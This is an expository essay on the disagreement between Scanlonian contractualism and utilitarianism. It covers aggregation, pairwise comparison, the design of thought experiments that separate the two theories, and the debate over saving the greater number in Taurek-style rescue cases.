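# Contractualism and utilitarianism: the cases on which they disagree

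## What do contractualism and utilitarianism say?

Utilitarianism and contractualism are two theories of what makes an act right or wrong. Utilitarians judge an act by the total well-being it produces, counting everyone's well-being equally. Contractualists judge it by whether anyone it affects could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill gave utilitarianism its classical form. Contractualism descends from the social contract theories of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, but moral philosophers now usually use the word for the theory that T. M. Scanlon sketched in 1982 and developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Adherents of both theories condemn murder, theft and most other familiar wrongs. They disagree when helping some people means harming others or failing to help them.

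### The greatest sum

According to act utilitarianism, you should choose the available option with the greatest sum of well-being. To find it, you estimate how well each affected person would fare under each option and add up the figures for each option. *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) divides the theory into three claims. Welfarism is the claim that only people's well-being makes one state of affairs better than another. Sum-ranking is the claim that their well-being should be combined by adding it. Consequentialism is the claim that the right act is the one with the best consequences. A person can reject one claim and keep the others. For example, an economist who ranks outcomes by the well-being of the worst-off person rejects sum-ranking but is still a welfarist and a consequentialist. Philosophers call the adding of gains and losses across different people aggregation,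 and it is the part of utilitarianism that contractualists most want to avoid.

Rule utilitarians apply the same standard to rules. They hold that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general adoption would produce the most well-being. Critics object that when breaking a rule would do more good than keeping it, the reason for having the rule is also a reason to break it.

Utilitarians disagree about what well-being is, with candidates such as pleasure and the satisfaction of desires. Scanlon (2025), in *Morality and Responsibility*, thinks there is some truth in each, and adds that friendship may make a life better even for someone who has no desire for it. The dispute matters less when the stakes are severe pain, paralysis or early death, which are bad on all of these views.

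### Scanlon's formula

According to Scanlon's 1998 formula, quoted in full in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules for people's conduct that nobody "could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". Cohen (2015), in *The original position and Scanlon's contractualism*, gives the examples of theft and lying, which are wrong because people can reasonably reject principles that permit them. The test depends on the reasons people would have for objecting, not on any actual agreement. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), Scanlon somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests otherwise.

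A principle, in Scanlon's sense, is a general claim about whether some consideration is enough to justify acting in a certain way in circumstances of a certain kind. "You may break a promise whenever keeping it is inconvenient" is a principle, though a bad one. Scanlon gives several reasons for testing principles rather than single acts. When many people act alike, as with pollution, effects too small to notice can add up for one person. A sacrifice that is minor when made once may be ruinous as a standing duty. People also want to be able to count on things. Someone who values her privacy wants to be confident that other people regard her letters as off limits, not just that nobody happens to read them tonight. Scanlon argues that since this confidence depends on the principles people generally accept, his theory avoids the instability that troubles rule utilitarians, because its principles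 are more than a means to some good that a well-chosen violation might increase.

In his 1982 essay "Contractualism and Utilitarianism", published in Sen and Williams's collection, Scanlon explains why he asks whether people could reasonably reject a principle rather than whether they could reasonably accept it. He credits the point to Derek Parfit. Suppose a principle puts severe hardship on a few unusually self-sacrificing people who are willing to bear it for the general good. They could reasonably accept the principle, but they could also reasonably reject it if another principle would spare everyone hardship on that scale. The hardship should count against the principle even if the people who suffer it are willing to do so.

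Whether it is reasonable to reject a principle depends on the alternatives. You can't reasonably reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. The word "informed" excludes agreement based on false beliefs, and "unforced" excludes agreement to terms that people accept only because they can't hold out for better ones. Critics suspect that "reasonably" already involves a moral judgement, which would make the formula circular. Scanlon replies that the word concerns only what a person has sufficient reason to do, given a specified range of considerations. For example, it can be unreasonable to disbelieve clear evidence, but nobody thinks that saying so is a moral criticism. This reply leaves the problem of how much moral content the weighing of reasons already has. Scanlon admits in *Morality and Responsibility* that he is still struggling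 with it.

Contractualists count only personal reasons, which are reasons a person has to object to a principle because of how it would affect his or her own life or standing. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* lists physical harm, poverty, ill health, and being unable to trust others or to make free choices. Anyone in the same position would have these reasons, so a peculiar taste does not qualify. But personal reasons are not limited to well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that survives as long as nine people in ten keep off it. If a principle lets only a privileged racial minority walk on the grass, everyone else can object to the disrespect, even if the rule they would prefer keeps everybody off. A utilitarian can object to the principle only on the basis of its effects on happiness.

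The feature of contractualism that matters most for its disagreement with utilitarianism is what Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon’s Contractualism* (2021), calls the individualist restriction. Under this restriction, only the personal reasons of single individuals can be grounds for rejecting a principle. Nobody may object on behalf of a thousand people, though each of them may object on their own behalf. The simplest way to apply the restriction is pairwise comparison, which compares the strongest complaint, or individual objection, that any one person has against each of two principles. The principle that faces the stronger complaint is rejected, however many weaker complaints there are on either side. In Scanlon's 1982 essay, the strength of a complaint depends both on how bad the person's position would be in absolute terms and on how much better the alternative would make it. Scanlon allowed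 exceptions in 1998 for equal and nearly equal burdens, and in 2025 he gave up strict pairwise comparison while keeping the core of the restriction.

### Two other theories of agreement

Philosophers have built quite different moral theories on the idea of agreement. David Gauthier, the most prominent modern follower of Thomas Hobbes, derives morality from a bargain among self-interested people, each of whom cooperates because it is to their advantage. The terms of a bargain reflect bargaining power, so if one farmer can last the winter without a deal and her neighbour cannot, she will get the better terms. The word "unforced" in Scanlon's formula excludes this kind of pressure. Scanlon describes a further difference by calling his own theory interactive. Your reasons bear on what I can reasonably reject even if I don't care about you and you can do nothing for me.

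John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), wanted principles for the basic institutions of a society. He imagined people choosing them behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows his own talents, social position or idea of a good life. Each chooser looks after his own interests, but he has to consider every position because he might turn out to be anyone. Scanlon's people know who they are, but they don't insist on their own advantage because they share the aim of finding principles that none of them could reasonably reject.

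In his 1982 essay, Scanlon argues for keeping these two ideas separate. A self-interested chooser behind the veil might accept a small risk of a dreadful life in exchange for a better average, and the economist John Harsanyi used such a choice to argue for maximizing average well-being. But the people who end up with the dreadful lives may still have a reasonable complaint, since they could point to another arrangement under which nobody would have fared nearly so badly.

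### Content and acceptance

Scanlon expects a moral theory to answer two questions. The question of content is what it is for an act to be wrong, and so what we are thinking about when we wonder whether an act is wrong. The question of acceptance is why we should let the answer normally override our other aims. Scanlon uses Plato's treatment of the second question to show that it is harder than it looks. The answer "because it would be wrong not to" is circular, and "because honesty pays" is more like a bribe, since it appeals to self-interest.

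Utilitarians hold that an act is wrong when it produces less well-being than the agent could have produced, and that we should care about this because well-being plainly matters. Nobody needs an explanation of why a child's pain is worth relieving. A free-standing moral fact, such as that lying is wrong apart from any harm it does, looks mysterious by comparison. Bentham even held that words like "ought" and "right" have no meaning unless tied to utility. In his 1982 essay, Scanlon attributes much of utilitarianism's hold on philosophers to this contrast, and contractualism is his attempt to remove the mystery another way. On his account, an act is wrong because one could not justify it to everyone it affects, and we should care because living with others on terms that each has reason to accept is a good way to live.

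Scanlon supports this by introspection. He writes that when Peter Singer's well-known article on famine convinced him, he thought about how much good his money could do, but also, separately, that it would be wrong not to help at so little cost to himself. A utilitarian can attribute the second thought to upbringing, as Scanlon acknowledges. His larger concession is that if wrongness turned out to be something entirely different from what contractualists say it is, informed people would presumably still agree about which acts were wrong, and the wish to be able to justify oneself to them would still be a motive for avoiding those acts. So a convincing account of why we care about morality does not establish that contractualists are right about its content.

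The theories also differ in scope. Utilitarianism applies to the whole of morality, whereas Scanlon has claimed since 1998 that his contractualism describes only the part he calls "what we owe to each other."

### The separateness of persons

A visit to the dentist is worth the discomfort because it saves the same person from worse pain later. Rawls thought that utilitarians take this reasoning, which is sound within one life, and apply it to a whole society as if it were one person. He charged that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick similarly objected that someone whom others sacrifice for their own benefit has only one life and gets nothing in return for the loss. Sen and Williams compare the role of persons in utilitarian reasoning to that of individual petrol tanks in an analysis of a country's petrol use.

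Utilitarians deny that they ignore the separateness of persons. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, cite R. M. Hare, who held that equal concern for people means giving equal weight to their interests, as utilitarians do. Each person who would gain from a sacrifice also has only one life. Respecting people cannot require compensating everyone who bears a burden, since anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need accepts that some will pay so that others benefit. Contractualists cannot insist on compensation either, because Scanlon's formula also sometimes requires a person to bear an uncompensated burden to spare someone else a heavier one.

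Chappell and Meissner also respond to the worry that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable, like banknotes. They imagine someone with two poison victims and only enough antidote for one. They agree that indifference would be the wrong response, but argue that a utilitarian can value each victim separately, feel torn between them, and still see the death of the one she cannot save as a loss for that person's sake.

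These replies seem good enough against the charge as Rawls worded it, but they don't resolve the dispute about aggregation. A person can give everyone's interests equal weight and still doubt that losses of four to Ben and four to Cal should together outweigh a loss of six to Ann, when nobody suffers a loss of eight.

### A sum and a pairwise comparison

Suppose a village can lay its new water pipe along a northern or a southern route, and the choice affects only three villagers. The numbers represent each villager's well-being.

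| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern route | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Southern route | 8 | 6 | 6 |

The utilitarian adds along the rows:

- Northern route: 2 + 10 + 10 = 22.
- Southern route: 8 + 6 + 6 = 20.
- The northern total is larger by 2, so the village ought to choose the northern route.

The contractualist reads down each column, looking for complaints. For simplicity, we assume that well-being is the only relevant personal reason and that the numbers represent how well each villager would fare under a principle that permits the route in question.

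- Against the northern route, Ann has a complaint of 8 − 2 = 6. Ben and Cal have none.
- Against the southern route, Ben has a complaint of 10 − 6 = 4 and Cal has a complaint of 10 − 6 = 4. Ann has none.
- The strongest complaint against the northern route is 6 and the strongest single complaint against the southern route is 4. Ann can reasonably reject a principle that permits the northern route, so choosing it would be wrong.

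Ann's case rests both on the size of her loss and on the fact that, at 2, she would be worse off than anyone is under the southern route.

Without Cal, the totals are 12 for the northern route and 14 for the southern, so the utilitarian sides with Ann. With Cal, the northern route has the higher total, and each further villager in his position would add another 4 to its lead. The pairwise comparison stays at 6 against 4 in every case.

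## How is a case built to make the two theories disagree?

Utilitarians and contractualists agree that it is wrong to poison a neighbour for her savings, so that judgement gives no reason to prefer either theory. The utilitarian reaches it by weighing the neighbour's life against the money, and the contractualist by considering the objection she would have. If the savings would pay for operations that save five people, the utilitarian's weighing favours poisoning her, but her objection is as strong as before. A judgement about what to do can count for one theory and against the other only when their verdicts differ, as they do here.

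A separating case is an invented choice on which the two theories imply different verdicts. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, compares such cases to scientific experiments, because philosophers construct them so that one theory permits what another forbids. Some real choices also divide the theories, but they usually involve so many other factors that it is hard to know which ones we are reacting to.

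### What a conflict can lead to

Philosophers use verdicts about cases to develop moral theories through a method that Rawls named reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements. You start from considered judgements, the ones you make when you are well informed and calm, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. You look for principles that fit them, and where a principle and a judgement clash, you change one or the other. Philosophers call keeping an appealing principle and giving up the judgement "biting the bullet". In the wide form of the method, which Rawls preferred, you also weigh rival principles, the arguments for them and your beliefs about psychology or economics, and you can revise any judgement.

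Suppose a contractualist finds that her theory favours one person over a thousand others, and she is firmly convinced that the thousand should come first. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon lists what she might do:

- She can revise the judgement, if the theory explains enough else about right and wrong.
- She can revise the theory, for example by admitting new kinds of reason for rejecting a principle or by changing her mind about which reasons are sufficient.
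- She can drop the theory for another one. She then has to ask how the new theory answers the question of acceptance.

Scanlon adds that she might instead say that the question of acceptance needs no answer, because an act's wrongness is reason enough not to do it. He rules out none of these responses in advance. He also insists that the judgements at issue concern what seems true to the person reflecting, not what people commonly think, so she could not settle the matter with a poll.

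Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, argues that how much a single conflict should count against a moral theory depends on whether moral theories are more like mathematical theorems or scientific theories. One counterexample refutes a theorem, whereas one awkward result is a strong reason to doubt a scientific theory but doesn't refute it, because something may have gone wrong in the experiment.

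### The recipe

In the simplest case that separates the two theories, either one person loses an amount of well-being L, or each of n other people loses an amount s. Everyone starts equally well off, and nothing else is at stake.

- Pairwise comparison sets L against s. It protects the one if L > s.
- The utilitarian sets L against the group's total loss, n × s. The sum protects the many if n × s > L.
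- The two verdicts are therefore opposed exactly when s < L < n × s.

The contractualist cannot side with the many while the utilitarian sides with the one. That would require s to be larger than L and n × s to be smaller than L, which is impossible when n is at least 1.

Let L be 100 and s be 1.

| n | Total loss of the many | The sum favours | Pairwise comparison favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | the one | the one |
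| 100 | 100 | neither | the one |
| 101 | 101 | the many | the one |

With 50 people on the other side, the utilitarian and the contractualist both forbid letting the one person bear the loss, so the case doesn't test the theories. With 100, the disagreement is mild, since the utilitarian permits either option and the contractualist still forbids letting the one person bear the loss. With 101, the utilitarian requires what the contractualist forbids.

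If s equals L, the inequality fails. Each person in the group then stands to lose 100, so the strongest complaints on each side are equal, and strict pairwise comparison gives no reason to favour either side. The utilitarian favours the group as soon as it has two members, because 200 is more than 100. If s is greater than L, both theories favour the group.

Dividing the inequality by s gives the minimum group size, since n must be greater than L/s. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, imagines doctors who can give one person twenty more years of life or give five more years to each of a thousand others. Here L/s is 20/5 = 4, so a group of five would have been enough, with a total of 25 years against 20. With Parfit's thousand people, the totals are 5,000 against 20. He thinks the thousand could reasonably reject a principle that favoured the one, and the larger group supports this claim better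 because, with only five, a reader could attribute the small difference in totals to rounding. In Scanlon's Transmitter Room, which sets one man's painful shocks against the pleasure of millions of football viewers, s is far smaller and n far larger. A drawback of big groups is that people may not be able to grasp what a million small losses add up to.

### Other features to vary

Changing the number of people tests aggregation, but the theories can disagree even with only one person on each side. Suppose Dora's well-being is 20 and she stands to lose 8, while Eli's is 90 and he stands to lose 10. The utilitarian protects Eli, because his loss is larger. On Scanlon's 1982 account, Dora may have the stronger complaint, because she would fall to 12 and Eli only to 80.

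Risk can remove a disagreement as well as create one. In the case where either one person loses 100 or 101 people lose 1 each, the disagreement can disappear if none of the 102 knows who will be the one. Under a policy of sparing the many, each person has a 1 in 102 chance of losing 100, an expected loss of about 0.98. Under a policy of sparing the one, each has a 101 in 102 chance of losing 1, an expected loss of about 0.99. Sparing the many gives everyone slightly better prospects, so a contractualist who judges complaints by prospects agrees with the utilitarian. A contractualist who judges complaints by what actually happens to each person still disagrees.

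You can also add a promise or a right to the case. Suppose you have promised to help Dora, but the same help would do Eli a little more good. The utilitarian counts the promise only through its effects on well-being, whereas under contractualism Dora may have a personal reason to object to a principle that lets you break it. Another way is to replace Dora with a dog, or with a person who will exist only if you choose a particular option. The utilitarian still adds up well-being, but it is unclear whether a dog or a merely possible person can have a complaint.

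### Controls

Someone who changes two of these features at once cannot tell which one changed the reader's judgment. Furman (2021), in *What Use Are Real-World Cases for Philosophers?*, compares a good thought experiment to a headache drug trial in which patients who do and don't take the drug are alike in age, weight, sleep and smoking. Her clearest philosophical example comes from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the boy slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. The motive, the victim and the payoff are the same, and the only intended difference is that Smith kills the boy while Jones lets him die.

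In a test of aggregation, three features need to be the same on both sides:

- **Desert.** If the one person caused the accident by driving drunk, readers may side with the many because they think he should bear the cost.
- **Special duties.** If the one is your daughter, or a patient whose care you have accepted, readers may side with her whatever they think about adding.
- **Doing and allowing.** If the only way to spare the many is to push the one off a bridge, readers may refuse because they object to killing.

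In the safest design, everyone affected is a blameless stranger to the agent, and she merely allows a loss whichever option she takes. Her choice must also affect no one else, because the utilitarian counts every loss, and fear among the public could change which option the utilitarian favors.

The case needs a further control because contractualists assess principles, and a principle applies repeatedly. Suppose the same 101 people must each give up 1 whenever some new person would otherwise lose 100. After 101 occasions, each of them has lost 101, more than any of the people they spared would have lost. They now have the strongest complaints, even though no one has added losses across different people. So either the choice must be rare, or s must stand for everything a person would lose under the principle over a lifetime.

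Transplant, a famous case against utilitarianism, shows why these controls are needed. A doctor can save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Kamm stipulates that the six are equal in all morally relevant respects, which rules out differences in desert. Most people think the doctor may not do it, but they could think so without rejecting the adding up of lives. They may think that killing the one is worse than letting the five die, or they may object to treating a man's body as a supply of parts.

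The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a pair of cases from Scanlon's 2008 book *Moral Dimensions*. In the first, a scarce drug can save either one patient or five others, and Scanlon thinks it permissible to give it to the five. In the second, a doctor withholds the drug from the one patient in order to transplant his organs into the five once he is dead, which Scanlon thinks impermissible. Both cases involve five lives against one, and the doctor kills no one in either. So the objection to taking the organs cannot simply be an objection to saving the larger number or to killing.

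The drug case doesn't involve taking anyone's organs, but it still doesn't fit the recipe, because all six patients face death and so s equals L. We can fix this by supposing that the whole dose would save one stranger from a loss of 100, while dividing it would save each of 101 other strangers from a loss of 1. Someone who gives the whole dose to the one stranger is now much more likely to be refusing to add up different people's losses.

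### Too strange or too thin?

Some philosophers doubt that judgements about invented cases are worth much, however carefully the cases are controlled. Dowding sorts these doubts using two terms from social science. An experiment has internal validity if the feature the experimenter varied caused the result, and external validity if the result holds outside the laboratory.

Strange cases threaten internal validity. In an essay on abortion, Judith Thomson imagined seeds that drift in through the window, take root in the carpet and grow into people. Readers have to guess whether these are people in the full sense or something more like plants, and their guess may change their verdict. Dowding cites Jakob Elster for the view that we cannot trust our intuitions when a story is too fantastic. This is a good reason to avoid cases like Thomson's, but it is hardly an objection to the recipe, since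 a drug shortage is not fantastic.

A more serious worry is that an invented case may be too thin, leaving out facts that would change our judgement. Furman imagines a scientist who tests matches in a vacuum to keep out interference and concludes that striking them does not cause fire. Her moral example is the ticking bomb, where torturing a terrorist will reveal the bomb's location in time. Most people accept the torture. Critics reply that torture usually produces false information, and that people reverse their judgement once the story includes this fact. Furman recommends using real cases to check what the inventor has left out.

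Jonathan Dancy goes further in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* (1985), arguing that it is "hopeless" to extract principles from imaginary cases and apply them to real ones. A real case may share every feature that explained our verdict on the imaginary one but have another feature that changes the verdict.

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, raised a related problem for what he called contrast arguments, which use one matched pair of cases to infer how much a feature matters elsewhere. Rachels used one to argue from the drownings to euthanasia. According to Kagan, such arguments tacitly assume that each feature adds a fixed amount of value wherever it occurs. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a counterexample drawn from Kant, for whom happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when he is vicious. To use made-up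 numbers, happiness might raise the value of a virtuous person's life from 4 to 10 and lower that of a vicious person's from −2 to −5. Anyone who looked only at the virtuous pair would conclude that happiness always adds 6.

Kagan's point means that we cannot infer from the drug case, where numbers count, that they count equally when the doctor has to use a scalpel. But the method can still test claims that are supposed to hold everywhere. Utilitarians hold that the greater sum decides in every combination of circumstances, and strict pairwise comparison is just as general, so a single well-controlled case in which either gives a verdict that seems clearly wrong is evidence against it.

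Kamm answers the charge that the cases are artificial by saying that they are unrealistic on purpose. Someone who proposes ordering more of the drug may be giving good practical advice but has not said who should get the dose there is. She also does not generalize from one case. She told Alex Voorhoeve in *Frances Kamm* (2009), a published interview, that she thinks a doctor who would go on to save five lives should not get an organ ahead of a janitor. This seemed to support the principle that we should not treat people merely as means. Then she imagined having organs for five people across a river she was too weak to cross, and thought she could favour a patient who would be strong enough to carry the organs over. She concluded that the principle was too simple.

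Voorhoeve suggested that Kamm's verdict on the doctor might be a habit. We seldom know what people will do with the lives we save, so we learn to ignore it, even when we are told. Kamm answered that she could suppose the doctor was going straight into surgery and still see the difference, and that she did not believe habit limits our reasoning so much. This is not a strong reply, since a habit might feel the same to the person who has it. But Kamm doesn't rely on the verdict alone. She also wants a principle that explains it and that, on reflection, expresses something worth caring about.

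Barbara Fried, a legal scholar, objects to the choice of cases. In *What does matter?* (2012), she observes that in the standard examples the outcomes are certain, the agents are individuals and not institutions, the victims are identifiable people close by, and the decision happens once. The repaired drug case has all four features. Most accidental harm, however, comes from ordinary activities, such as driving, that impose small risks on many people. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried argues that principles which really avoid adding up people's claims work only for "a handful of oddball cases" and would forbid almost everything if applied to everyday risks. Changing the drug case can meet part of this objection. The drug can have only a chance of working, and a health ministry can replace the doctor. But if Fried is right about everyday risk, contractualists could successfully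 defend their view of the drug case and still have no usable rule for activities such as driving.

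## When everyone would lose the same, must the larger group be saved?

Strict pairwise comparison ends in a tie when everyone at risk would lose the same. In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from a 1977 article by John Taurek, six swimmers are stuck on two rocks as the tide comes in, five on one rock and one on the other. The only lifeguard has time to reach just one rock. She can save everyone there, but whoever is on the other rock will drown. All six are strangers to her.

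Utilitarians think the lifeguard should save the five, because five deaths are worse than one. Most people agree, but contractualists have trouble explaining why. Each of the five can object to a principle that lets the lifeguard leave him to drown, but the lone swimmer can object just as strongly to a principle that lets her leave him. None of the five can strengthen his objection by mentioning the other four, because their deaths don't happen to him.

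### Taurek's coin

Taurek thought the tie was real. In his example, described in Lawlor's *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, David needs all of your life-saving drug, and five other people need a fifth each. Taurek denied that it would be worse, period, if the five died. It would be worse for each of them, and David's death would be worse for David, but nobody would suffer five deaths. *Is Saving More Lives Always Better?* (Reich 2022) uses pens to illustrate Taurek's contrast between people and objects. If you can bring either one pen or five, you bring five, because the value of pens adds up. Taurek thought that reasoning this way about people treats them as objects.

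He had a second argument, which Parfit (1978) sets out in steps in *Innumerate Ethics*. Suppose you could save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. If the choice belonged to the second stranger, he would be permitted to save his own arm. What you ought to do must be the same as what he ought to do. So it can't be true that you ought to save the life. Parfit asks whether some difference between you and the second stranger could mean that you ought to do different things. One obvious difference is that the arm is his. If people may give their own limbs and lives extra weight, then David's right to keep a drug he owned would be little evidence of what a stranger should do with it.

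The first argument is harder for a contractualist to dismiss. According to Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, Taurek held that we treat people with equal concern and respect only if we give each of them an equal and positive chance, so we should toss a fair coin. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, doubts that Taurek thought the coin toss was compulsory. A contractualist can argue for tossing a coin without relying on Taurek, because it gives each swimmer a chance of one half and any other procedure gives somebody less. In later work, Otsuka traces scepticism about numbers to unease about adding up different people's claims on the agent for help, and many philosophers who are not sceptics share that unease.

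Equal losses don't have to lead to a coin toss. Scanlon mentions Elizabeth Anscombe's view that the rescuer wrongs nobody, whichever group she saves. Véronique Munoz-Dardé agrees, but concludes that the rescuer should therefore do the most good and save the larger group.

### The tie-breaking argument

In 1998 Scanlon tried to show that the lifeguard owes it to the larger group to save them. His argument is easiest to follow if Alan is alone on one rock and Bob and Christine are on the other (the names are Doggett's).

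1. If only Alan were in danger, the lifeguard would have to save him. So any principle that nobody can reasonably reject must recognise a positive reason to save each person.
2. Now add Bob on the second rock. His reason balances Alan's, and she may save either. Bob's presence has changed what she may do.
3. Add Christine next to Bob. If the lifeguard may still save Alan, she may decide exactly as she could have done without Christine there.
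4. Christine can object that this gives her life less significance than the others' lives. Her reason must at least be able to break the tie, so the lifeguard must save Bob and Christine.

Christine's complaint is about how the principle treats her, which is why Scanlon could present it as a personal reason.

Doggett replies that Christine makes a difference even if the lifeguard is allowed to save Alan instead, because a lifeguard who goes to the second rock has to take Christine as well as Bob. Doggett then adds Diane to that rock. On Scanlon's view the lifeguard already had to go there, so Diane doesn't change the boat's destination either, yet nobody accuses Scanlon of ignoring her. This reply seems right, since taking full account of an additional person doesn't always change the verdict.

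Otsuka's objection is more serious. Taken alone, Christine's claim only ties with Alan's, and so does Bob's. Christine's claim tips the balance only because Bob's already offsets Alan's, so the two claims defeat Alan's in combination, which the individualist restriction was supposed to rule out. Scanlon now accepts the objection and agrees that neither Bob nor Christine, taken alone, had a sufficient reason to reject a principle that lets the lifeguard save Alan. He also thinks that Christine's complaint about making no difference was a sound criticism of the way he was comparing reasons, not an additional personal reason.

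### Balancing equal claims

Scanlon borrowed much of this argument from Frances Kamm, who returns to it in a reply to Otsuka, *Aggregation and two moral methods* (2005). She matches each person on one side with one person on the other. In the rocks case, the lone swimmer's interests balance those of one of the five, and the four people left over help determine that the lifeguard should save the larger group. Rahul Kumar makes a similar proposal, in which the matched reasons "neutralize" each other.

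Doggett argues that there is trouble whether or not a reason drops out once another reason has balanced it. If the reasons to save Alan and Bob drop out, only the reason to save Christine remains. But then Christine's danger is part of the explanation of why there is no reason to save Bob, which is very odd. If all three reasons stay in force, the reason to save Christine seems to help by joining the reason to save Bob, and a follower of Taurek can ask why they should combine at all. He can accept that there are more reasons to save Bob and Christine, but say that the reason to save Alan is as powerful as any number of others like it.

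Kamm prefers the word "balanced" because she thinks the matched reasons remain reasons, and Scanlon agrees. So they need to explain who may add up the reasons that remain, and in what role.

### Scanlon's new argument

Scanlon used to see the rocks case as a conflict between his theory and a firm moral judgement. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* he writes that this underestimated the problem, because ignoring numbers also conflicts with contractualism itself. Contractualists must take everyone's reasons into account, which a principle that lets the lifeguard save the smaller group fails to do. He missed this because he relied on pairwise comparison, which he now calls the "strictly bilateral" interpretation of reasonable rejection. When the choice is between five people and one, this method compares the one with only one of the five, so it leaves out the other four people's reasons.

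He therefore gives up pairwise comparison but keeps the core of the individualist restriction. He changes which opposing reasons an objector has to consider.

Scanlon's model is a father deciding whether to stay late to work on a paper. His wife would like help with a project, and his daughter would like him to listen to her music practice. Together these may be reason enough to go home, even if neither would be alone. This kind of adding is uncontroversial because one person is weighing all the reasons in a single decision.

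Now suppose Alan is considering whether to reject a principle that permits the lifeguard to save Bob and Christine.

- His reason for rejecting it is that he wants to live.
- Bob's and Christine's reasons to want to live are both reasons for Alan not to reject it. They add up for him as the father's reasons do.
- Alan's reason and Bob's counterbalance each other, and Christine's remains. Alan cannot reasonably reject the principle, so the lifeguard may save the two.

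It is harder to show that the lifeguard must save the larger group. Scanlon uses a case with A, B and C on one rock and W, X, Y and Z on the other. Can W reasonably reject a principle that permits her to save the three?

- W's reason for rejecting it is that he wants to live. He can't add the reasons of X, Y and Z, because they are not his personal reasons.
- The reasons of A, B and C all count against rejecting it, and they do add up.
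- So W seems to have one reason for rejection and three against, even though he belongs to the larger group.

The individualist restriction leads directly to what Scanlon calls a surprising asymmetry, in which reasons against rejecting a principle add up but reasons for rejecting it do not. His solution is to consider both effects of rejection. If W rejects the principle, A, B and C will drown, but X, Y and Z will live. The reasons of X, Y and Z counterbalance those of A, B and C, which leaves nothing to oppose W's own reason. W can therefore reject the principle. X, Y and Z can each reject it by the same argument, so it would be wrong to save the three.

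Let m be the size of the objector's own group and k the size of the other group. The objector has one reason for rejection. There are k opposing reasons, but the other members of his group offset m − 1 of them, which leaves k − (m − 1). Rejection is reasonable if this number is less than 1, that is, if k < m.

| Objector | m | k | Cost of rejection | Can he reject? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, if the principle permits saving the three | 4 | 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 | Yes |
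| A, if the principle permits saving the four | 3 | 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 | No |
| Anyone, with three on each rock | 3 | 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 | No |

In the last row, the burden is as weighty as the objector's own reason, so nobody can reject a principle that permits saving either group. All of this depends on the reasons being equivalent. We can't tell from the pairing alone how many cases of paralysis could balance a death, or whether a sore throat could break a tie between two lives.

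### Where the adding happens

The condition k < m means that the objector's group is the larger one. So when everyone would lose the same, Scanlon's verdict will always match the utilitarian's, and he reaches it by counting people. He has moved aggregation into the reasons that one person has to weigh, and he more or less says so when he claims to have put it in "the proper place".

Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, distinguishes between using numbers in the rule that the lifeguard follows, such as "save the larger group", and using them in the argument for having that rule. Zhang thinks an individualist theory excludes them only from the argument. Individuals might have strong personal reasons to want a rule that takes account of numbers. By this standard Scanlon's solution is still suspect, because he counts the lives of X, Y and Z in the argument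 for the rule.

Zhang proposes that each member of the larger group has a personal reason to want equal consideration. If the lifeguard saves Alan, she gives up two lives for his sake, when she could have saved Bob by giving up only one. Bob can complain that she was willing to give up more for Alan than for him. This does give Bob a complaint of his own based on the numbers. But the complaint still adds two lives together, and a follower of Taurek would ask for whom the loss of two lives is greater than the loss of one.

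The least convincing step in Scanlon's argument is the introduction of X, Y and Z. He does not let their reasons support W's rejection, but does let them cancel the reasons against it. In a case like this, the effect is the same. The restriction still matters in other cases, since people with small losses, however many they are, can never together supply a reason for rejection if none of them has a sufficient reason alone.

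Utilitarians and Scanlon also disagree about what the lifeguard does wrong if she saves the lone swimmer. Utilitarians say she brings about a worse outcome, while Scanlon says she wrongs each of the five, since each of them could have rejected any principle that permitted it. This lets him answer one of Zhang's objections, that the tie-breaking argument can't explain why the larger group's claims seem to get stronger as the difference in numbers grows. Scanlon replies that nobody's objection to drowning gets stronger because other people are on the rock. Leaving a larger group is a greater wrong, as Kamm had observed, but Scanlon says this is because the lifeguard wrongs more people.

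None of this would force Taurek to change his mind. Alan could agree that Bob and Christine each give him a reason to withdraw his objection, but add that neither stands to lose more than he does. Scanlon admits that he has no general explanation of how several opposing reasons make one reason insufficient. Still, Alan would have to say that a millionth person on the other rock gives him no stronger reason to withdraw than the first did, which is a strange way to take everyone's reasons into account.

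### Weighted lotteries

A weighted lottery is a compromise between tossing a coin and saving the larger group. In Jens Timmermann's version, the lifeguard draws one of the six swimmers' names and goes to that person's rock. Reich, following Ben Saunders, treats the rescue there as a second stage. Once the draw has settled where the boat goes, the people on that rock are no longer in conflict, and leaving some of them behind would waste lives. Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, argues that such a lottery is fair and that Scanlon's and Iwao Hirose's objections do not refute it.

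| Procedure | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.33 |
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |

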